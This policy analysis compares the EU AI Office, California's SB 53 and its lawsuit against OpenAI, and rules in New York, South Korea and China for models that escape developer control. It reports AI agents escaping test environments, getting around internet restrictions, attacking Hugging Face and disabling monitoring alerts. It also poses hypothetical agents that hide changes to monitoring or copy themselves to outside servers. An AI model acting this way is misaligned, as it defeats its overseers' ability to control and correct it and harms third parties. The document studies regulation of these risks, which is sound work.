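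The terms will put off some of the best candidates. Contracts start at one year and can't run beyond six, the jobs are in Brussels, and applicants must be EU citizens with a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. The citizenship rule is normal for EU institutions, and a regulator that handles trade secrets has reasons to be careful about whom it hires. But experience in testing models for loss of control is concentrated in San Francisco and London, so the rule shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

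Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if all 40 new recruits joined the safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have about 80 people, half the recommended number. Pour Demain may be counting staff outside the unit too, which would narrow the gap. It is an advocacy group, and its figure is a judgement about workload, but the figure looks reasonable compared with the British institute's 100 or more technical staff.

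The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, one of them for loss of control. The contractors are to run workshops on how the harm could occur, develop evaluation tools, design a reference procedure for risk assessment and keep monitoring the risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the loss-of-control lot at €1.8 million. That is about £1.6 million at the exchange rates in Transformer's article, or roughly nine days of the British institute's yearly funding, though that funding pays for everything the institute does.

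The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: technical assistance for AI safety*, specifies that the new evaluation tools are to be private to the Commission. This is a sensible response to test recognition, at least until the first developer has seen the tests run on its model. For the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Commission chose a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The loss-of-control lot calls for similar work on a harder subject, since a benchmark for weapons knowledge mainly has to measure what a model can do.

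The Commission is also building its own secure test environments to check the most advanced models, according to etailment, a German trade publication that cites the technology news site Heise. The Commission gave no details when asked. It needs these environments partly for their hardware. The Office can download a model with public weights, but somebody still has to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes and would need 15 specialised chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Testing hundreds of copies working together would take many more chips.

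Two other projects have dates but are mainly about cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, announced a European evaluation capacity that should be operational in 2027 and will support the Office's regulatory work. The plan also includes a platform, built by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, where operators in sectors such as energy and health can try out AI for cybersecurity in simulated environments. According to it-daily's *European Commission Action Plan*, the platform is due to start at the end of 2026. The Office may benefit from it, because simulated networks of this kind would suit tests of whether an agent breaks out.

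The plan also promises a European "blueprint" for access to advanced models, which the Commission will write with ENISA to guide European organisations that want to use the models for cybersecurity. Had it existed, it might have shortened the negotiations over ENISA's terms in June, though it would not have affected the US order.

### The Scientific Panel and outside evaluators

When the Commission set out the Office's structure in May 2024, it included a lead scientific adviser to guide the quality of model evaluations. The Scientific Panel provides broader advice. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June, with two-year terms. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

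The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send one to the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classed as having systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then, but need not, use its powers to look into the matter after informing the AI Board.

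The panel can issue an alert without proof that a company broke the law, which makes alerts well suited to loss-of-control risk. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the DseWiki episode, but the panel could have sent the independent researchers' findings to the Office as grounds for suspecting a risk from the models involved. The Office would then have had a formal reason to evaluate those models.

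However, the panel can only raise the alarm about something it has noticed. Its 60 experts work outside the companies and have no standing access to the companies' models or logs, though the Commission can request information on the panel's behalf. In early June the panel could have read the British institute's report on Mythos, but it had no European test of the model to consult.

The Commission has at least told the panel about its own questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen, in opening remarks to the panel on 9 October, said the August requests asked whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. The summaries that compliance firms had circulated did not mention this subject. A company's written answer to that question is reliable only if the company understands its own systems. OpenAI would presumably have answered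 yes in June, although its agents had already been on the internet by then.

The Code normally requires companies to use independent outside evaluators as well, but a company may go without them if it has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. This exception could matter because Christoph describes evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models as even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The developer also chooses the evaluators. METR was free to criticise OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and did, but OpenAI decided which dates METR's researchers could examine. Evaluators appointed by the Commission would not have to accept such terms. The Commission can recruit them from the panel, which could then do more than advise if enough of its members have the time and no recent contracts with the companies.

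### The criticism and the Commission's reply

Brando Benifei told AFP that the law had correctly anticipated agents going rogue, but that the Office has nowhere near enough staff to match the risks. He wants the Commission to guarantee it political backing, operational independence, resources and technical staff. On 18 May, he and four other members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, had warned in a letter that the Office's resources did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Harshvardhan Pandit, the Dublin researcher, also thinks the Office needs far more people and technical expertise. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, complained in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most advanced models.

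Regnier replied that the rules are "fully fit for purpose". He told AFP that people can feel safe at home in Europe because of the EU's safeguards, and the Commission points out that the Act has already forced companies to hand over information. These replies defend the law, but Benifei criticised the people who apply it and have to test the models.

The Commission's actions on staffing answer the critics better than Regnier's comments did. It has advertised the 40 posts, hired contractors and announced an evaluation capacity, all of which it began before the October interviews. But the plans also support much of the critics' point, because most of the new capacity arrives in 2027, after newer models have replaced the first ones the Office was supposed to check. Mythos 5 was already out of date when ENISA began to test it.

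The Commission can't guarantee the recruitment on its own either. It reserved the right to postpone or stop it depending on the budget, and the EU's annual budget needs the agreement of the member states' governments and the European Parliament, where Benifei and the other signatories of the May letter have a vote.

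## California's frontier AI law and lawsuit, and whether the AI Office is the only regulator

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, ten days after the Commission sent the company its second set of questions. The state also has its own law on the most capable models, in force since 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU's legislators, California's wrote a model that evades its developer's control into the binding text. This makes it hard to call the AI Office the only regulator with an explicit remit over misaligned behaviour, even before considering other countries.

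### How SB 53 defines the danger

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers "frontier developers", which the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but is well below California's. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

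Most of the law's duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
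- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The entry on evading control is close to the Code of Practice's definition of loss of control and, unlike Recital 110 of the AI Act, is binding. The legislature's findings at the start of the law also list "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks.

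The main limit on California's law is the size of the harm it covers. Suppose Tern, the invented coding agent, stopped obeying its developer and destroyed customers' data worth $200 million. That would easily count as a significant impact on the market in Europe. It would not meet California's legal definition of a catastrophe, though it might be evidence that a catastrophe five times as large was foreseeable.

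A separate definition, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer has to report. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing them or copying them out, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

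The law uses the term "loss of control" here without defining it, and the incident must cause an injury. If a model copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a month without hurting anyone, neither the entry on model weights nor the one on loss of control would apply. The EU's definition of a serious incident at least includes serious harm to property, which California counts only above $1 billion.

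The entry on deception requires no injury. If Tern hid changes it had made to its developer's own monitoring software, the developer might have to report it to California, even though the AI Act would not require a report. The entry wouldn't apply if Tern did the same to a customer's monitoring, because only the developer's controls are covered. A developer could also argue that the deception had not materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first.

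The Hugging Face attack fits these categories badly. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category is left. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions on internet access, but that isn't the same as deceiving the people who set them. A later case fits the deception category better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that was reportable would depend on how the agents did it and how much danger it revealed.

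The harm requirement was added late. While SB 53 was still a bill, a California Senate press release gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident, without mentioning injury. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, later amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

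### Reports, internal use and penalties

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Code's longest deadline is also 15 days, but its deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five.

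Members of the public can file reports too. That would have suited the people who run DseWiki and RubyGems, who qualified for neither of the AI Office's complaint channels. The agency must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

California's law is much clearer than the EU's about unreleased models. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic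 risk from internal use.

For OpenAI's research model, this avoids the European argument about when a company places a model on the market. The law doesn't define "internal use", so OpenAI might say that a test run is development instead. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes development.

The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. California would treat the laboratory in the Rotterdam example as a frontier developer from the day training began. But because the laboratory sells nothing, it would fall below the $500 million threshold and would not have to write a framework or send summaries. It would have to report the escape if somebody was injured, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

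Even for large developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is about ten minutes of sales, compared with about 11 days of sales for the maximum fine under the AI Act. A company breaks the law if it violates its own published framework, even if no harm follows. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its handling of catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

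Under SB 53, no state official has to approve the framework or has the power to test a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI notes that even Governor Gavin Newsom thought the bill "does a little, not enough".

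A California bill on independent verification organisations, SB 813, passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered in July would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission.

SB 53 does more than EU law to protect an engineer in San Francisco who reports a worrying alert. Her employer may not retaliate if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about activities that she has reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or violate SB 53. The protection covers only employees who work on assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most of her colleagues. It also would not cover a report to a foreign regulator such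 as the AI Office.

### The suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the lawsuit that followed the first by any state over the attacks. Several other attorneys general are also investigating.

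In the California Attorney General's Office *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He says OpenAI had promised secure test environments and constant oversight but removed its models' protections during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. He rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable.

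That argument avoids a difficulty in regulating misalignment, which is that nobody may have intended the harm. Bonta has to show that the company knew its models could behave this way and tested them carelessly, but he doesn't have to explain what the agents were pursuing or why. OpenAI's record of the 27 June alert, and of the advice to let the test continue, is likely to be among his most useful evidence.

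Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is a new figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count could presumably include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, the Commission had asked on 6 November how many cases there were, and ten days later California had published an answer.

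The state has incomplete information, though. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows of and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) emphasises this alleged obstruction. The complaint and OpenAI also differ on how the company discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company, whereas OpenAI writes in its technical report that an internal alert about another intrusion led to the discovery. No court has tested either account.

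Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing and development safe. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, this would mean monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also asks for civil penalties and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found in their own models. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The disclosures by Anthropic and Google support his claim about other developers. But his reply doesn't address whether OpenAI's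 earlier statements about its safeguards were true, and a company can mislead its customers about a problem its rivals share.

### Why Bonta relied on older laws

The complaint's caption cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the Civil Code's provision on stopping a public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people.

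SB 53 could still enter the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles SB 53's offence of not complying with a published framework. But his two main claims don't depend on SB 53.

SB 53 provides for a penalty but doesn't allow for ordering a company to change how it tests models, and its list of incidents may not cover the July attack. The older laws let a court issue orders, and they apply even if the model is too small or the damage too limited to meet SB 53's definitions. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes the complaint's explanation that the technology may be new but the state's bans on harming and deceiving the public are not.

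The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law look tiny at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts can instead count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, because there were so many separate misleading communications. If Bonta proves that OpenAI's safety statements misled its customers, each statement could count, and the total penalty could be large because ChatGPT has so many customers.

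Public nuisance is the less conventional claim. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. There is some precedent for using nuisance law against a dangerous product. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), another appeal court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But lead paint was in houses all over California, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked particular computer systems, some of them abroad. IBTimes UK mentions non-public data from Australian government websites. Bonta will have to show that a considerable number of people were affected, or faced a real enough danger. Reuters reports that he alleges disruption to local organisations and services.

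If he wins, the order could cover what happens inside the laboratory before release, where the AI Act's reach is most disputed. But the order would come after the attack and rest on a general law, and a judge with no technical staff would have to decide what a secure test environment is.

### New York, Illinois, South Korea and China

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began as a stricter law than California's. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, including the one on evading control, but keeps a 72-hour reporting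 deadline, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI, and Lansing notes that several states have adopted bills similar to California's. Any state that copies California's definitions also copies the phrase about evading control and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle and monitor safety incidents. The article that imposes these duties does not name loss of control. A misaligned model would fall under it as a safety risk, much as it falls under "systemic risk" in the EU, but the Korean act has no recital to support that reading. The science ministry can inspect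 a company and order corrections or suspensions, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000).

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, deal mostly with content, training data and users' rights. They don't mention loss of control, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses humans losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

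The British and American testing institutes know more about misaligned models than most of these regulators, but they have no statutory power over developers and depend on companies' agreement. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which does have power over exports. The department used that power against Anthropic in June 2026 on national security grounds, but its order did not require the company to make its models easier to control.

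### The regulators against the five questions

| Regulator | Does its mandate name the risk? | Do developers have binding duties? | What can it see? | What can it compel? | Where does its authority reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | In a recital and the voluntary Code | Yes, to assess and reduce systemic risk | Documents, incident reports and the model itself | Safeguards, withdrawal from the EU, fines of up to 3% of turnover | The EU market; models in testing are disputed |
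| California | Yes, in the law itself | Yes, mainly to publish and follow a framework | Incident reports, summaries on internal use, subpoenaed documents | Penalties of up to $1 million; other orders only through a court | Development and internal use, but most duties need revenue above $500 million |
| New York, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Civil penalties through a court | Largely as in California |
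| South Korea | No | Yes, for the largest models | Documents and inspections | Corrective orders, with very small fines | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users |
| China (2023 rules) | No | Yes, mostly on content and data | Filings and assessments by service providers | Suspension of a service | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| UK and US testing institutes | At most as a research subject | No | What developers agree to show | Nothing | Wherever a developer agrees |

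### Federal attempts to override the states

By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, a November 2025 statement from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress that July. By November, supporters were trying again through the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban.

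In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit can stop a state from enforcing one, and the threat of being sued may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

Federal legislators were debating AI regulation again when Bonta filed his suit. According to Reuters, some proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Such a law could give the United States a national regulator for loss-of-control risk. It could also override SB 53 if it included a broad preemption clause. Because consumer protection and nuisance law apply to every business, Bonta's suit might survive, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the clause.

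### Does the word "only" hold?

California has a better claim than the EU to regulating loss-of-control risk explicitly, if "explicit" means that a binding provision names the risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which the AI Act's articles don't mention. SB 53 also names a specific misaligned behaviour, deceiving the developer, and expressly covers internal use, where the summer's incidents began. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in the state. California was also the first to sue after agents escaped, and it obtained a count of incidents that the company had not made public.

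Defenders of the AI Office can reply that naming a risk is the easiest part of regulating it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' own reports and summaries. If a summary looked wrong, neither the agency nor the attorney general could use SB 53 to demand the model's weights and run tests on it. The Commission can do both, and it can order a model off the European market without a judge's approval. It can also act on a risk of far less than $1 billion in damage. South Korea's ministry can issue orders too, but they are backed by a fine too small to matter much to OpenAI.

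The AI Office is not the only regulator with an explicit remit over misaligned model behaviour. California has had such a remit since January 2026 under SB 53, which words it more plainly than EU law does, and New York will have one in 2027. But the Office is unusual in combining this remit with the power to examine a model itself and remove it from a large market.

That combination still exists mostly on paper, as the months without access to Mythos showed. California's law is weaker, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenas and a case in court. A developer in San Francisco deciding in late 2026 how to run next week's test would probably worry more about Bonta than about the Commission. The Commission would matter more in deciding whether to release the model in Europe, provided the company believed the Commission would use its powers.
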